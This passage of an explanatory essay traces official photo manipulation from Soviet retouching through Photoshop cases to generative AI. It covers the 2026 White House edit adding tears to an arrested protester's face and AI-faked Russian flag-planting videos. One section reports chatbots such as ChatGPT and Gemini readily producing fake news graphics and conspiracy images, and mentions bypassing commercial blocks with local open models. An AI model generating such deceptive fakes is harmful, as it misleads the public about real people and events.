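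Retouchers could also restore people they had removed. A 1908 photograph shows Lenin playing chess on Capri while several people watch. One of them, the philosopher Vladimir Bazarov, died in Stalin's purges, and retouchers removed him in 1939 along with Zinovy Peshkov, who had emigrated to France. By the 1960s Peshkov was back in the picture, but a faint pillar stood where Bazarov had been, according to *How to fool all of the people, all of the time* (Fountain, 1998).

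The Hoover Institution review describes an odder compromise from 1964. The authorities were about to clear the name of Faizulla Khodzhayev, an Uzbek leader whom the state had shot in 1938, but had not yet announced it. A local party history was to include a group photograph with Khodzhayev in the front row. Leaving him out would soon look wrong, but showing him would get ahead of the announcement, so someone hid most of his face behind a large beard, though he had never had one.

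King found no central office that did this work. *How Photos Became a Weapon in Stalin's Great Purge* (Blakemore, 2018) quotes him as saying that "a word in an editor's ear" or a discreet telephone call was enough. Some instructions were marked on the pictures themselves. Waschik reproduces a photograph of Soviet leaders on Lenin's mausoleum with crosses over the heads to be removed, next to the finished version without those heads.

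### The flag over the Reichstag

Soviet photographers also retouched pictures to improve them. On 2 May 1945, Yevgeny Khaldei of the news agency TASS photographed soldiers raising a red flag on the roof of the Reichstag, the German parliament building in Berlin. Khaldei staged the scene after Soviet troops had taken the building, according to The Moscow Times' *Iconic but Staged War Photo Honored in Berlin*.

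One of the soldiers seemed to be wearing a watch on each wrist, which suggested he had been looting. Khaldei scratched one off the negative. Scraping a negative lets more light through to the paper, so the spot prints dark, like a sleeve or a shadow. Accounts differ on who noticed the watch. The Local's *New truth revealed about famous WWII Reichstag photo* (2008) says Khaldei saw it himself when he developed the film in Moscow. The blog Alex Lim Colorization credits the editor of the magazine *Ogonyok* and mentions a later claim that the object was a wrist compass.

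In later versions, Khaldei darkened the background with smoke, as if the battle were still going on, and replaced the flag with a larger one that filled with wind. He altered other pictures too, including one of the Brandenburg Gate, where he added a tank cut from another photograph and painted a line of aircraft overhead. Ernst Volland, who curated an exhibition of his work, said that Khaldei saw no ethical problem in this and would answer, "It's a good photo. I made it." The exposure of the staging and retouching has done the flag photograph little harm, perhaps because Soviet soldiers really had taken the Reichstag.

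### Readers with scissors and ink

Retouchers could alter the next edition of a book, but people still had earlier editions at home. Possessing a photograph of Trotsky was a crime after 1929, so many owners cut or inked faces out of their own copies. The biographer Helen Rappaport, quoted by Blakemore, says some families destroyed pictures of their arrested relatives. Even Anastas Mikoyan, a senior party leader throughout the purges, was afraid enough to black out disgraced colleagues in his private archive.

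In 1934 the artist Alexander Rodchenko designed an album for the state publisher to celebrate ten years of Soviet rule in Uzbekistan. Three years later Stalin purged the Uzbek leadership, and the album became illegal. Rodchenko covered the faces of the dead officials in his own copy with thick black ink. He was used to altering photographs, and Daffner describes how precisely he scraped highlights into his own prints with a razor. King found Rodchenko's copy of the album in 1984, and in The Photographers' Gallery's *David King* (2005) he says it took him many years to find an undefaced one.

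Soviet institutions were less careful than Rodchenko. In 1936 the censors gave libraries, schools and bookshops access to their lists of banned works, and these institutions began clearing their own shelves. They were so afraid of missing something that they also threw out harmless textbooks and even Marxist classics. By the end of 1938 the authorities had destroyed well over 10,000 titles by more than 3,500 authors, by Waschik's count, and had given up on a plan to inspect all 400,000 libraries. Some censors held posters up to the light to look for Trotsky's profile in the folds of a banner. Retouching was a small part of this effort and took only a few skilled people, while the whole censorship apparatus was unable to clear Trotsky from the country's libraries.

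### Why so much of the work was crude

Many of these alterations are easy to see. A photograph from 1924 shows Trotsky and his wife in the back of a car, and in the 1936 version someone has crudely pasted a figure over them. King asks why a state with so much at stake accepted such poor work. His practical explanation is that good retouching depended on the retoucher's skill and the time available. He also wonders whether the regime wanted readers to notice the removal, as "a fearful and ominous warning", or whether some retouchers left traces on purpose, as a reminder that the victims might return.

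Steinberg (1998), reviewing an exhibition from King's collection in *Exposing Stalin's "retouching"*, had the impression that the makers of the crudest pictures meant to intimidate. Readers who remembered the earlier edition would certainly have understood what a missing face meant, but those who had never seen it would only have noticed a smudge. Intimidation also fits poorly with King's account of retouching arranged through quiet telephone calls.

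There is better evidence that crude retouching came from haste and poor skill than that it was meant to intimidate. The police arrested officials faster than publishers could correct their books, and when a book was too important to stop, censors scratched out or blackened faces in finished copies. The work was also poor in periods when the state was killing far fewer people. In a review of King's book *The Commissar Vanishes*, Flewers recalls a pamphlet about the wartime career of Leonid Brezhnev, who led the country from 1964 to 1982. Brezhnev's head was twice its proper size and the join showed under his chin, though nobody had any reason to intimidate readers with such a picture.

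Soviet editors could also get away with crude retouching, because no newspaper in the country could print the original beside the altered version, and a reader who spotted a join had good reason to keep quiet.

### Prague and Peking

On 21 February 1948 Klement Gottwald, the communist prime minister of Czechoslovakia, spoke from a palace balcony in Prague, four days before his party took full control of the government. A photograph shows Vladimír Clementis, who soon became foreign minister, standing behind him with the photographer Karel Hájek. The state charged Clementis in 1950 and executed him on 3 December 1952. Its propaganda department then erased both men from the photograph, according to On This Date in Photography's *March 31* (2018). Prague City Museum's *February 1948 in Prague* includes the unretouched print and the altered version.

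The case is famous because Milan Kundera opens his novel *The Book of Laughter and Forgetting* with this balcony scene, in a passage that Numéro Cinq (2016) quotes. In Kundera's account, it was snowing, Gottwald was bareheaded, and Clementis put his own fur cap on Gottwald's head. The party distributed hundreds of thousands of copies of the photograph, and after the retouching only the cap was left of Clementis. Kundera may have invented the detail about the cap, but both the original and the retouched prints exist.

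Chinese editors in 1976 made much less effort to hide their retouching. Mao Zedong died on 9 September, and photographs of the memorial ceremonies show the country's leaders standing in a line, including his widow, Jiang Qing, and three of her allies. Opponents called these four the Gang of Four. *Peking Review* printed one of the pictures on 24 September. The new leadership arrested the four on 6 October, and when another official magazine printed the same picture in November, the line had gaps where they had stood and x's replaced their names in the caption.

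The altered memorial line-up looks more like an announcement that the four had lost power than an attempt to delete them from the historical record, which is how *Doctored Photos Remove Gang of four from History*, a New Zealand article from the following year, treats it. Readers had seen the original only two months before, and the x's in the caption showed that something was missing. Deletion better describes some of the other alterations, such as a 1976 reprint of a photograph of Mao on campaign in 1947, in which a valley replaces Jiang Qing. King's idea of a warning suits the memorial line-up better than it suits most of the Soviet pictures.

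### Official pictures altered by computer

By 2008 any press office could alter a photograph in minutes, a job that had once taken a trained retoucher hours. On 9 July that year Iran's Revolutionary Guards held a missile test, and their media arm, Sepah News, published a photograph of four missiles rising from the desert. Agence France-Presse (AFP) distributed it, and the *Los Angeles Times*, the *Chicago Tribune* and other newspapers ran it on their front pages. The next day the Associated Press (AP) distributed a nearly identical picture from the same source, with three missiles in the air and one still on its launcher. Bloggers and *The New York Times* compared the two. Someone had hidden the missile that failed to launch by adding another in flight, cloned from the missiles and smoke on either side. AFP told its clients that the image was apparently altered, and people online made parodies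 with many more missiles.

North Korea's state news agency also used cloning to make a force look larger. On 26 March 2013 it released a photograph of hovercraft landing troops on a beach during an exercise. Alan Taylor, a photo editor at *The Atlantic*, noticed that some of the hovercraft seemed to be copies and that several had soft, unnatural edges. He had no original to compare it with, so he relied on repeated details in the picture. AFP had distributed this photograph too, and withdrew it.

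Democracies have also altered official pictures, sometimes for reasons that hardly seem worth the risk. In November 2008 the US Army released a portrait of Ann Dunwoody, who was about to become the country's first female four-star general. Bob Owen of the *San Antonio Express-News* noticed that someone had replaced the office behind her with an American flag. Two months earlier he had caught the Army issuing portraits of two dead soldiers that were identical except for the face, name and rank. AP withdrew the Dunwoody picture and suspended its use of photographs supplied by the Defense Department. An Army spokeswoman said the change broke no rules because it did not misrepresent anything. But AP did not allow even harmless additions or removals, because its clients could not check each change themselves.

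On 14 September 2010 the Egyptian state newspaper *Al-Ahram* printed a photograph of five leaders walking down a red carpet at the start of Middle East peace talks, with President Hosni Mubarak at the front. In the original, taken at the White House two weeks earlier, Barack Obama led the group and Mubarak was at the back. The Egyptian blogger Wael Khalil posted the two versions together. The newspaper's editor, Osama Saraya, did not deny the change. He called the picture "expressionist" and said it conveyed Mubarak's leading role on the Palestinian question. Soviet editors never had to defend altered photographs in this way, because nobody could question them in public.

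India's Press Information Bureau retracted an altered photograph much faster. On 3 December 2015 it tweeted a picture of Prime Minister Narendra Modi looking out of an aircraft window at floods around the city of Chennai. The window showed a suspiciously sharp view of flooded buildings directly below, and Twitter users saw at once that it had been pasted in. The real view was a hazy one of flooded land. The bureau deleted the picture, explained that it had merged two photographs, and called this an error of judgement. Modi had flown over the floods, so the alteration only made the visit look better, but jokes about him displaced coverage of the disaster.

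The last case hardly depended on deception. On 30 November 2020 Zhao Lijian, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, tweeted a composite image of a grinning Australian soldier holding a bloody knife to the throat of an Afghan child. The Chinese artist Fu Yu had made it on a computer. Eleven days earlier, an official Australian inquiry had reported credible evidence that Australian special forces had unlawfully killed 39 people in Afghanistan. Scott Morrison, Australia's prime minister, called the picture repugnant and false and demanded an apology. China refused and said Australia should be ashamed of the killings. Twitter left the post up, and the dispute put the picture in news reports around the world.

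Few people would take Zhao's picture for a news photograph, and the charge behind it came from Australia's own inquiry, so there was little to expose. Morrison's protest brought it a larger audience than Zhao could probably have reached alone. The other governments wanted viewers to believe their pictures were unaltered photographs, so a second version or a duplicated hovercraft was enough to embarrass them.

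### Who holds the original

Soviet censors had less control over a picture once it left the country. Early in 1938 the agency that exported Soviet films warned the party leadership that it could not recut films already showing abroad when someone in them fell from favour. Waschik reports 72 affected passages for 1936 and 404 for 1937. Officials considered sending specially trained staff to Soviet trade missions to cut the prints there. A government that posts a photograph online today has the same problem immediately, because strangers have copies it can't retrieve.

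The time between alteration and exposure has shrunk. Trotsky did not reappear on the steps in a Soviet album until 1990, whereas the added Iranian missile was exposed after about a day. The same computers and networks that made the alteration easy also let bloggers find a second version and publish the comparison. Governments have continued to publish altered images, as Russia did with its satellite images of the shooting-down of flight MH17.

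These changes matter less where a government still controls the press. Most North Koreans had no way to read what Taylor wrote about the hovercraft, so at home the photograph worked much as a Soviet one would have. Elsewhere, even a quick correction can come too late. Newspapers with the Iranian picture on their front pages were already on sale when AFP warned its clients about it.

Any comparison of the two periods can draw only on alterations that were detected. Adams (2014), in *The vanished and the defaced*, points out that King's book exists only because some unaltered pictures survived in print. The Hoover Institution reviewer adds that if only the retouched version of a photograph had survived, researchers would doubtless have accepted it. The software-altered pictures from 2008 to 2020 described here are likewise only the ones somebody caught, and nobody can say how many others went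 unnoticed.

The Soviet record is relevant to the dispute about generative AI mostly as evidence that altering pictures was not the hard part. The state had enough retouchers, even if many were not very good, and it still failed to keep Trotsky out of its own libraries. Photoshop made alteration easier some thirty years before generative models did, but the spread of originals hurt the governments that used it more than faster editing helped them. Photoshop still needed a source picture, and those pictures exposed several of these governments. A government that uses a generative model to alter a real photograph, as the White House did, still runs that risk.

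When censors managed to hide the originals, the effect could last for decades. One of the most familiar pictures in the Soviet Union showed Lenin with the writer Maxim Gorky. In a Dutch bookshop, King found the uncut original, which shows 27 other people standing around them at a congress in 1920. He told Fountain that when he showed it to Russians, he could see them wondering whether he had added the others himself.

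## How generative models alter and invent pictures

Retouchers had to paint whatever they added to a photograph, and Photoshop users usually had to copy it from another picture. A generative model can produce it from a written description. Image generation began to expand beyond a small research field in 2014. In *Image Generation Models*, Shirvani (2026) credits its progress mainly to better algorithms, more computing power and more data, including the vast number of captioned pictures on the internet. Many of today's image generators use a method called diffusion.

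### Removing noise until a picture is left

A digital picture is a list of numbers, three for each pixel, which give the amounts of red, green and blue. To train a diffusion model, a program takes a real picture with a caption and mixes in random noise, like the static on an untuned television:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

- x₀ is the original picture, with its numbers rescaled to run from −1 to 1.
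- ε is the noise, a list of the same length. Each number in it is a separate random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.
- t is the noise level, often a whole number from 1 to 1,000.
- aₜ sets how much of the picture survives at level t. It falls from nearly 1 at the lowest level to nearly 0 at the highest.
- xₜ is the noisy picture that results.

If one number in the picture is 0.6 and the noise drawn for it is −0.5, then when aₜ is 0.81 the result is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.44 × (−0.5), or about 0.32. The original value still has a large effect. When aₜ is 0.01, the result is about −0.44, which is almost pure noise. The square roots keep the numbers spread over a similar range at every noise level.

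A neural network then receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption, and estimates the noise. The training program added the noise itself, so it can measure the error in the estimate and adjust the network to reduce it. It repeats this with a huge number of pictures. To separate noise from a picture of a beach, the network has to learn what beaches usually look like, and it later uses those learned patterns to invent one.

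To generate a picture, the program starts with pure noise. It has the network estimate the noise in the image, subtracts a little of that estimate and repeats, typically a few dozen times. The early steps set the layout, and the later ones fill in the detail. Different starting noise produces a different picture from the same prompt, so a user who dislikes one result can ask for another.

To make the picture follow the prompt, many systems run the network twice at each step, once with the prompt to get an estimate c, and once without it to get an estimate u. The program then uses u + w(c − u), where w is a number the user or the company chooses. When w is 1, the result is c. Higher values, often around 7, exaggerate the difference the prompt made.

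Doing all this on full-size pictures is slow. Shirvani describes how diffusion models moved from working on pixels to working on a compressed version of the picture. A separate network, called an autoencoder, compresses the picture and can rebuild it. Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download from August 2022, compressed a picture of 786,432 numbers to 16,384, which helped it run on a good home computer. Some newer generators use related methods that need fewer steps, or build a picture piece by piece, as a chatbot builds a sentence.

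When a user asks for a burning prison in Tehran, the program produces an image that resembles pictures with similar captions, without checking whether such a fire happened.

### Editing, inventing and animating

To edit one region, such as a face, the user marks it and describes what should be there. The program generates only inside the mark. At every step it restores the original picture everywhere else, with the noise that the equation prescribes for that level. The network takes the surroundings as input, so the new part tends to match their light and grain. With many current tools, the user can skip the mark and just upload a photograph and type an instruction. The model then redraws the picture with the original as a guide. This is easier but less exact, because things the user never mentioned may change too.

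Generative models can create a whole scene without a source photograph. In November 2025, Ricker reported in *Google's Nano Banana Pro generates excellent conspiracy fuel* that Google's Gemini app easily made a picture of a second gunman at the scene of President Kennedy's assassination, and another of the White House on fire. The German newsroom CORRECTIV asked four chatbots for fake posts from real news organisations, each with an invented claim. According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Gemini built fake news graphics, only Meta AI refused*, ChatGPT made almost all of the posts and the most convincing ones, and Gemini imitated the BBC and *The New York Times*. Microsoft's Copilot complied but added a visible AI label.

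Models can also turn a still into video, which darkroom workers could not do. The user supplies the still as the first frame and describes the movement. The model removes noise from all the frames of a short clip together, so that a coat keeps its colour and a wall stays where it was. Because the face and the place come from a real photograph, the clip can show a recognisable person in a recognisable street doing something that nobody filmed. Shirvani lists the main difficulties as keeping long clips coherent, controlling the motion and needing far more computation.

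Face swapping is older than diffusion models. In the classic version, one network learns to compress faces into a code for pose and expression, a second learns to rebuild person A's face from that code, and a third learns to rebuild person B's. Compressing A's face and rebuilding it with B's network produces B's features with A's expressions. Voice cloning similarly extracts a numerical description of a voice from a recording, then uses it to generate speech in that voice from any text.

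The demands on the user differ mostly in what material they start from. The times below are rough and assume ordinary consumer tools.

| Use | Source material | Skill | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a face or region | The photograph | Writing an instruction or marking an area | Seconds to minutes |
| Invent a scene | None | Writing a prompt, then spotting errors in the results | Minutes |
| Animate a still | One picture | Describing the movement, and editing for anything long | Minutes per clip |
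| Swap a face in video | Pictures of the target, and footage of someone else | Finding footage with a similar build, pose and light | Minutes with an app, days for careful work |
| Clone a voice | Seconds to minutes of clear speech | Writing a script | Minutes |

For politicians, this material is online already. For a private citizen it may not be, unless the government takes the photograph itself.

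Companies try to block some requests, with mixed success. Technologists told Daepp and colleagues that they avoid these blocks by running open models on their own machines. Less skilled users are limited to what commercial tools allow. For example, AI pictures that circulated during a border conflict in India showed cartoon blood at most. Even a small obstacle can matter if it identifies people. Indian fact-checkers saw fewer cloned voices from ElevenLabs after the company began charging a dollar a month, because a payment ties the user to a named account.

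### The arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong

On 18 January 2026, protesters interrupted a service at Cities Church in St. Paul, Minnesota. One of the church's pastors is an official of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that detains and deports immigrants. Nekima Levy Armstrong, a former president of the Minneapolis branch of the civil rights organisation NAACP, helped lead the protest, and federal agents arrested her four days later.

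According to the Journal's timeline, Attorney General Pam Bondi announced the arrest on X at 9:28 a.m. Eastern. At 10:21, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a photograph of Levy Armstrong in custody, with an agent behind her. At 10:54, the White House posted the same photograph with her face altered. Image searches found no earlier copy of the altered version, according to The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026).

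In Noem's picture, Levy Armstrong looks calm and her mouth is closed. In the White House's version, her mouth is open, her forehead is wrinkled and tears run down her face, according to AFP's *White House X account alters protester photo to add tears* (2026). Large text across this version announces her arrest and calls her a "far-left agitator". The agent's badge and the lights behind the curtain are in the same positions in both pictures, so both come from the same photograph. Hany Farid, an image forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, overlaid the two and reached the same conclusion.

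Two smaller changes are harder to explain. The technology site Futurism noticed that her bright pink lipstick had disappeared, and EFF, an American digital rights group, says her skin had become darker. A model that redraws a face on instruction often changes details nobody asked it to change, so both could be side effects of a request to add tears. But someone may have asked for the darker skin, and there is no way to tell without the prompt.

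The White House has not said what software it used, and a test for Google's hidden watermark gave inconsistent results. Farid said in CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest* that someone had probably used AI. The best evidence is an experiment by *The New York Times*, which EFF quotes. Reporters gave Noem's photograph to Gemini and to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, asked for the same change, and got pictures nearly identical to the White House's. This makes AI the most likely explanation but doesn't prove it. The experiment also suggests that making the altered picture required only the ability to write a request.

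The post carried no label or other sign of editing. By that afternoon it had about 2.5 million views, according to the Daily Herald's *White House shares doctored image portraying arrested church protester in tears*, and Vice President JD Vance had reposted it. Officials did not deny the change. Kaelan Dorr, the deputy communications director, replied that the memes would continue, and another press officer, Abigail Jackson, mocked people for asking whether the picture was altered. NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* quotes an email from a spokesperson saying that the account "often posts memes to effectively communicate our message". In the same email, the spokesperson insisted that pictures of ICE detainees, which President Trump had shown reporters that Monday, were not altered.

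Levy Armstrong's lawyer, Jordan Kushner, was present at the arrest and said she had been calm throughout. The next day she released a video that her husband had filmed. Brook and Raza (2026), in *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images*, report that the video runs for more than seven minutes, from before she was handcuffed until she reached the government vehicle, and that she never appears to cry. When she asks an agent why he is filming her, he says the footage won't be on Twitter and adds, "We don't want to create a false narrative." In an audio message recorded during a call from jail, she said the video exposed the administration's manipulation and called her arrest political persecution. She was freed that day.

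Lawyers disagreed about how much the picture mattered. Kushner told CBS News that it could prejudice potential jurors. Jeffrey Lichtman, a defence lawyer with no part in the case, told The Intercept that some viewers could mistake her apparent fear for guilt, and that he would try to use the picture as evidence of a political prosecution. Ron Kuby, another outside lawyer, did not expect a judge to dismiss the charges or impose a serious penalty over it, and thought the federal case itself was the real outrage. She had few other legal options, because although Congress had banned nonconsensual sexual deepfakes in 2025, no federal law covered altered pictures of people in general, according to NOTUS.

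### The same job in a darkroom

If a generative model did make the change, most of the steps that removed the umbrella from the motocross picture would disappear or shrink. The editor would only have to upload a file, whereas the photographer had to make a large print. Noise would wipe out the old mouth and forehead, as the blade scraped the umbrella off the paper. Instead of adhesive film cut along an outline, the model would need a rough mark or just the word "her". Removing the noise would replace mixing and applying the paint, and also the airbrush, because the model generates the edges together with everything else. The editor would not need to rephotograph a print, since a file has no wet paint to hide.

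Generative AI saves the most work in the painting. Adding a sob to a face is harder than filling a patch of sky with one shade of grey, because a sob changes the forehead, eyes, cheeks and mouth together, and people quickly notice when a face looks wrong. A darkroom retoucher would have needed exceptional skill. An editor using Photoshop would probably have wanted a second photograph of the same woman crying, taken from the same angle, which didn't exist because she had not cried.

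The 33 minutes between the two posts do not show how long the edit took. The White House may have had the photograph before Noem posted it, and the edit may have taken one minute, with the rest spent on approval or on nothing. In either case, no Soviet retoucher could have worked that fast. The two offices either failed to coordinate or did not care, and Noem, a cabinet secretary, had published the original before the altered version went out, so speed did not help the White House avoid exposure.

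### Deceptive and open uses

Farid contrasted the arrest photograph with an AI video Trump posted in 2025 that shows him flying a fighter jet and dumping faeces on protesters. Farid found the video tasteless but not designed to deceive. Don Moynihan, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, also thought the arrest picture was worse than earlier ones, because the change was subtle and the result plausible.

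Daepp and colleagues turned this distinction into a taxonomy. Their 72 interviewees, 35 in Taiwan and 37 in India, gave 55 interviews that lasted 64 hours in total. The Taiwanese interviews took place around the election of January 2024 and the Indian ones in June 2024, just after the national vote. The researchers then went through every use of AI that came up, and every use of the word "deepfake". They sorted portrayals of candidates by whether the AI was obvious or hidden, and by whether the portrayal was promotional or derogatory:

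- Soft fakes are promotional and obvious. Indian influencers put Prime Minister Narendra Modi's face on a dancing rapper and gave him the attributes of a religious icon.
- Auth fakes are promotional and hidden, and the politician has authorised them. Indian campaigns dubbed candidates' speeches into other languages and sent out holiday greetings in their cloned voices.
- Deep roasts are derogatory and obvious. One put the faces of two opposition leaders on Bollywood actors who were lamenting their failures.
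- Deep fakes are derogatory and hidden, such as a speech altered to include something controversial.

The fact-checkers, journalists and officials interviewed had expected deep fakes to be the main misuse of AI. Fact-checking groups in Taiwan trained the public to spot them, and Indian media outlets and fact-checkers set up units to track them. In both places deep fakes turned out to be comparatively rare. The technology reporter Nilesh Christopher said that people in Indian politics had instead used AI to reach voters and make joke memes.

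Some uses did not involve portraying people. Content farms produced AI slop, which is cheap or absurd filler such as pictures of farmers replaced by robots. Others tailored material to a narrow audience. For example, someone altered an AI picture that had gone viral worldwide to refer to an event that concerned Indians. Operators also used AI to reword the same post many times, which the researchers call AIPasta, so that a coordinated campaign would look like many people writing independently. In Taiwan, where the aim was often to crowd out other topics, officials worried more about the quantity of such material than about how realistic any one item was.

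The interviews are better evidence of the range of uses than of their frequency. People paid to deceive voters have little reason to admit it to a researcher, and in Taiwan the team interviewed only people who track manipulation. Most interviewees were experts, so the label "obvious" largely reflects the judgement of people who know what to look for.

### Official memes

Daepp and colleagues designed their categories for candidates, but much of what the White House and Trump have published fits them well. AI pictures of Trump dressed as the pope, roaring beside a lion or conducting an orchestra are soft fakes. Another soft fake, from 20 January 2026, shows him holding an American flag in Greenland beside Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The fighter jet video is both a soft fake of Trump and a deep roast of the protesters. These were unlikely to fool many people, so revealing that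 they were fake could not hurt the government much.

A video that Trump posted in 2025 of FBI agents arresting Barack Obama is harder to classify. It looks more realistic, but anyone who follows the news would know that Obama had not been arrested. Eve Chiu, who runs the Taiwan FactCheck Center, told Daepp and colleagues that she used the same reasoning on a video of an American politician endorsing a Taiwanese party, because every major newspaper would have reported a real endorsement. This check works for presidents and senators, but it would not have helped with Levy Armstrong, since few newspapers would have reported whether a local activist cried.

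Her picture belongs with the deep fakes because it shows her in an unflattering state and the White House did not disclose the change. When officials later called it a meme, they in effect grouped it with the obvious fakes. David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, told Huamani that the word seemed meant to pass the picture off as a joke, like the earlier cartoons, and so protect the officials from criticism. Walter Scheirer of the University of Notre Dame was less critical, telling AFP that such pictures could count as today's political cartoons, though he thought they lacked decorum coming from a government.

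The Republican consultant Zach Henry, who generally praised the White House's social media work, defended the picture to Huamani. He said people who spend their lives online would recognise it as a meme at once, while their grandparents might think it was real and ask the family about it. He considered both reactions useful, since argument helps a post spread. If he is right, the manipulation in one picture can be obvious to some viewers and hidden from others, and a government can benefit from both reactions while admitting only to the joke. The taxonomy has no category for such a picture, though the problem will arise far more often for an official account with millions of followers of all ages than for an influencer whose audience knows what to expect.

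The arrest picture may have reduced trust in the administration's other images, though by how much is unknown. Farid asked why anyone who had seen it should believe the administration's images of Venezuelan drug boats. The White House's assurance that its detainee photographs were genuine suggests that reporters had begun to wonder whether they were.

### The Zelensky surrender video

The most famous wartime deepfake predates most of these tools. On 16 March 2022, about three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, a fake video appeared of President Volodymyr Zelensky at a lectern, telling Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms. Hackers posted it on the website of Ukraine 24, a national television channel, and put a text version in the ticker of the channel's live broadcast. Copies spread on Telegram and Russian social media.

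Placing the video with a hacked broadcaster was the cleverest part of the operation, because it briefly gave the message a credibility that an anonymous account would have lacked. The video was poor. Zelensky's head looked too big for his neck and did not match the sharpness of his body, which hardly moved, and many Ukrainians thought his voice was wrong. The makers seem to have used the face swapping available at the time, and a current model would have done much better.

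Better software might not have made the video convincing, though. Two weeks earlier the Ukrainian government had publicly warned that Russia might release a fake surrender video. Zelensky had also refused to leave Kyiv since the invasion began and had been posting videos of himself there. Within hours he posted another, calling the fake a childish provocation and suggesting that Russian soldiers lay down their arms instead. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter removed copies of the fake the same day. Daepp and colleagues argue that a deceptive portrayal has to fit what people already find plausible, and a sudden surrender by this president did not. The same clumsy video could have done real damage if he had been out of contact for a day or if Kyiv had been about to fall.

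Nobody has publicly established who made the video. Ukraine 24 blamed enemy hackers, Russia had the most to gain, and breaking into a national broadcaster suggests an organised group rather than a lone prankster. But sympathisers with hacking skills could have acted without orders, and no published evidence ties the video to a Russian agency. It therefore counts as pro-Russian but not as state-linked.

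## AI-altered videos of Russian advances in Ukraine

The fake Zelensky video could work only if viewers believed that a defiant president had suddenly given up. In the summer of 2026, Russian military units and war bloggers used much better video models to fake a far more ordinary scene, a soldier holding a flag in a ruined village. Viewers had already seen many real videos like this, because Russian soldiers had been risking their lives to film them since 2025.

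### Why a flag counts as evidence

Parts of the front in Ukraine have no clear line, only a wide zone that neither army controls. Drones make it dangerous to gather large forces, so Russian soldiers slip between Ukrainian positions in groups of a few men. People who map the war from public evidence depend on videos whose location they can establish. In October 2025, open-source investigators were trying to locate the front near Dobropillya, a city in the eastern region of Donetsk. The Conflict Intelligence Team's *Dispatch, Oct. 13-17, 2025* (2025) lists the evidence they were waiting for: "videos of attacks, drone strikes and flag displays".

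Russian units could film flag displays in settlements they had not captured. *Five-Meter-Tall Russians Go to War*, an article from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, describes the method, which soldiers call flag planting. A small group crept far ahead of its own lines, reached a building on the edge of a settlement, unfurled a flag in front of a drone's camera and ran. The men usually died soon afterwards. Russian officials presented the video as proof that Russia controlled the settlement, though it showed only that someone had briefly stood there.

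These claims also had an audience abroad. The Conflict Intelligence Team's *Sitrep for Dec. 26-29, 2025* (2025) reports that in late December commanders told President Vladimir Putin they had captured the town of Myrnohrad, and that videos appeared of a Russian soldier there dressed as Father Frost, the Russian Father Christmas. The team thought the announcement was probably meant to impress Donald Trump before he met Zelensky. Ukraine's General Staff, quoted in hromadske's *Russia's boastful claims of capturing Pokrovsk, Vovchansk and Kupyansk*, also called the filmed "little flag" an attempt to influence international negotiations.

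Careful map-makers record infiltration separately from control. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank that publishes daily maps of the front, estimated in its *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 1, 2026* (2026) that Russian forces seized about 90 square kilometres in August 2026. The figure rises to about 124 if it includes places they had only infiltrated. Anyone who counted every flag as a capture would have overestimated the month's gains by more than a third.

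### Inserting the soldier

Generative models made it possible to fake video of a soldier planting a flag in a settlement without sending anyone there. According to ISW's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026), the videos' makers start with real drone footage of the settlement, which ISW thinks they probably record for this purpose. A video model uses the footage as a reference and adds a soldier with a flag.

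Video models still make mistakes with moving people, so the makers have the camera pan away or zoom out soon after the soldier appears. Some videos cut from a close-up of a man waving a flag to a wide view of the settlement, so that he seems to be standing in it. Kuleshov's "creative geography" worked the same way a century ago. The makers also mix altered clips with authentic clips of flag-raisings in a single montage, which makes the altered ones more believable.

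On 12 August 2026 Zelensky announced that Ukrainian forces had liberated 26 settlements in the south-east. Two days later a Russian source posted a montage that seemed to show Russian soldiers still in place in several of them. Detection software rated the scenes from six settlements as AI-altered with high confidence, and investigators matched other scenes to five more. Filming real flags in all eleven settlements would have required sending a patrol to each.

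Many of the AI's mistakes were still visible. On 27 July the blogger Divgen, whose Telegram channel had more than 75,000 subscribers, posted drone footage of a soldier with a Russian flag outside Bilyi Kolodyaz, in the Kharkiv region. The soldier vanished partway through, followed by his flag. The Insider's *OSINT analysts say Russian military used AI to fake territorial gains* reports that a researcher compared the video with a satellite image and found the soldier was about three metres wide. In a video from August, a flag melted into a roof.

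### Why geolocation fails

Geolocation means establishing where a picture was taken by matching visible features to maps and satellite images. It easily exposes a recaptioned video, because the buildings don't match the place named in the caption. But the Bilyi Kolodyaz footage did show the outskirts of Bilyi Kolodyaz. The volunteer project GeoConfirmed found the exact coordinates and still concluded that someone had added the soldier with AI.

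In unaltered footage, a soldier who appears in the same shot as a building must have been near it, so identifying the building also locates the soldier. If an AI model could have added him afterwards, identifying the building only proves that a camera was there, and a drone can film a village that no Russian soldier has reached. Some bloggers even published maps or reference points with their videos to help people confirm the location.

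A confirmed location can still help expose a fake because it provides a scale. Suppose a house measures 12 metres wide on a satellite image and spans 120 pixels in the video. Each pixel then covers about 10 centimetres at that distance, so a 30-pixel-wide soldier next to the house would measure three metres across. This check will stop working when models can generate people at the right size.

Ukrainian units sometimes answer a false claim that Russia has captured a place by filming themselves there. The 21st Separate Mechanized Brigade did this in the village of Mohrytsia, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Claimed It Captured Mohrytsia*. But viewers can now doubt these videos too. On 18 July 2026, Russia's Defence Ministry said that a video of a Ukrainian flag going up in the city of Kostyantynivka was AI-generated, according to *МО* (2026) by the Russian state broadcaster RT.

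### The institute's count

ISW found at least 35 videos it suspected were altered with AI between 1 June and 30 August 2026, with eight in June, 13 in July and 14 in August. Commercial detection software classified at least ten of them as altered, with high confidence. The evidence for the other 25 or so is mainly visual flaws that analysts noticed, such as inconsistent shadows or soldiers of the wrong size. The videos featured at least ten regiments and brigades.

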